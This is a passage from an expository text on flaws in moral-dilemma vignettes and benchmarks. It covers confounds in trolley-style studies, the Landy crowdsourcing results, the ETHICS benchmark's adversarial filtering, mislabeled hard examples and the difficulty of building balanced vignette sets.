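The students approved and refused at about the same speed, roughly 5.7 seconds. The difference in speed that Greene's team reported in 2001 did not appear for either personal or impersonal dilemmas. For half of the students, the question spelled out the harm whenever it was a side effect. Their verdicts did not differ from the other students', but they took about a second longer over those dilemmas, which the revisers attributed to the extra words.

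A separate group of 62 students rated how emotionally arousing each dilemma was. The first group had been less willing to act in the more arousing dilemmas, and arousal accounted for about a third of the variation in willingness between dilemmas. Dilemmas in which your own life is at stake were rated more arousing (6.02 against 5.70 out of 7). These features may affect people through arousal, or arousal may be another variable correlated with them.

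Two problems remain. As in the 2001 study, the statistical tests treat the students, but not the dilemmas, as a sample. And in all 46 dilemmas, acting still saves more lives than doing nothing, the confound that Crone and Laham examined.

### Fifteen teams, five questions

Stories written by one group still reflect that group's choices, however carefully it revises them. Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020) measured how much this matters in *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests*. They gave five research questions to 15 teams without saying what the original researchers had found, and each team wrote its own materials for the questions it took on. One question was whether people think better or worse of someone who keeps working without needing the money. The researchers then randomly assigned the resulting 64 sets of materials to more than 15,000 people in two large samples.

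For four of the five questions, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Even on the question with the narrowest range, effects ranged from −0.37 to 0.26 standard deviations. On the question about needless work, the average effect in the first sample was 0.33 in favour of the worker, and the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.30 across sets of materials. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about one team in seven would write a study in which the true effect points the other way.

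When the researchers repeated the whole project with new participants, the 64 effects correlated at 0.92 with the first set. Different materials for the same question may still give different results, so replicating a finding with the original vignettes is very weak evidence that it doesn't depend on them.

The differences had little to do with skill. Knowing which team wrote a study did not help predict the size of its effect, and dropping the 18 sets that outside scientists rated as least informative changed little. Teams chose their own measures and designs as well as their own stories, so the effects would probably vary less if only the vignettes differed. Still, the best protection is to have several people write cases independently and to record the writer as another column in the table.

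### Filtering out the easy cues

Machine-learning researchers found the same problem in larger sets and tried an automatic remedy. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples on which most people agree. For the commonsense part, paid writers described one clearly wrong act and one that was not, with only small differences in wording.

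The researchers then filtered the test examples. They trained two small language models on 80% of the examples and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this with five different splits so that every example received a score for how badly the models did on it. The hardest examples became the Hard Test. The idea is that a small model that does well on an example has probably picked up on a surface cue, and the method doesn't require anyone to identify that cue in advance.

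Hendrycks and colleagues also reported a surface-only baseline, which averages the meanings of a story's words and ignores their order. These are the percentages correct on the commonsense questions:

| Model | Ordinary test | Hard Test |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Word averaging | 62.9 | 44.0 |
| BERT-base | 86.5 | 48.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4 | 63.4 |

If the filter had only removed cues, word averaging would have fallen to 50%. It fell to 44%, which suggests that the filter favoured stories whose wording points to the wrong answer. This makes the test demanding, but a low score partly reflects how misleading the selected stories are.

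Filtering for questions that models fail can also collect mislabeled ones, since a correct answer is marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that models find difficult, and reported that 23% of a sample of 598 had wrong labels. Accepting the corrected labels raised the best model's accuracy from 42.5% to 53.0%. ETHICS may have fewer wrong labels because Hendrycks and colleagues kept only examples on which several people had agreed, but the filtering itself does not exclude mislabeled examples.

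The filter applied only to the test questions, so the training examples kept their cues. A BERT model trained on them gave a 55% probability that it was clearly wrong to advise "Lauren" to be sterilised "to improve the gene pool", but 46% when the name was "Ruth".

Models have since reached high scores on the benchmark. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, no longer a recent model, scores 89% to 96% on ETHICS, depending on the prompt. At 96%, few wrong answers are left to help tell one rule from another. Lower scores can be an artefact of marking. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average of 78.5% for six models, but some of the errors were hedged or slangy verdicts that its keyword matching could not score.

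Later projects therefore examine reasoning, not just verdicts. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) uses only ETHICS items whose answer seems to depend on moral considerations rather than on matching surface words, and it compares the reasons that people and models give. *MoReBench* (2025) scores models' reasoning on 1,000 scenarios against more than 23,000 human-written criteria. Examining reasoning makes it harder for a model to succeed through a giveaway in the question, though a model that has learned what good moral reasoning sounds like might still do well.

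### What the repairs cost

The number of stories in a crossed design grows quickly. The switch and footbridge cases differ in nine ways, and crossing all nine would take 512 stories for a single plot. Many of those stories would be strange because they would separate features that normally occur together. For example, a writer can easily describe someone shoving a man so that his body stops a trolley. To make the man's death a side effect of an equally forceful shove, the writer has to put him in the way of something on a narrow bridge. Readers may not believe such stories, or may respond to their oddness, which then becomes a confound in the cells that were hardest to fill.

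Language models make it easy to write many cases, but this difficulty remains. Kilov and colleagues wanted five vignettes for each of 200 combinations of moral concern and social setting. GPT-5.4 wrote 4,532 candidates, but four combinations, mostly involving sanctity, still fell short of five. A single model may also repeat the same habits of phrasing across the whole set, so it is a poor substitute for independent writers.

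The other drawback of a balanced set is that it no longer resembles life. Kilov and colleagues object that curated vignettes pick out the morally relevant facts for the reader, whereas in real problems those facts are mixed with everything else. Balancing also changes how often features occur together. Someone who pushes another person to their death usually means to harm them, but in a crossed battery the harm is incidental in half of the pushes. As with the Moral Machine, forecasting verdicts on real cases would require reweighting the averages, which is possible only if someone has counted how often each combination occurs.
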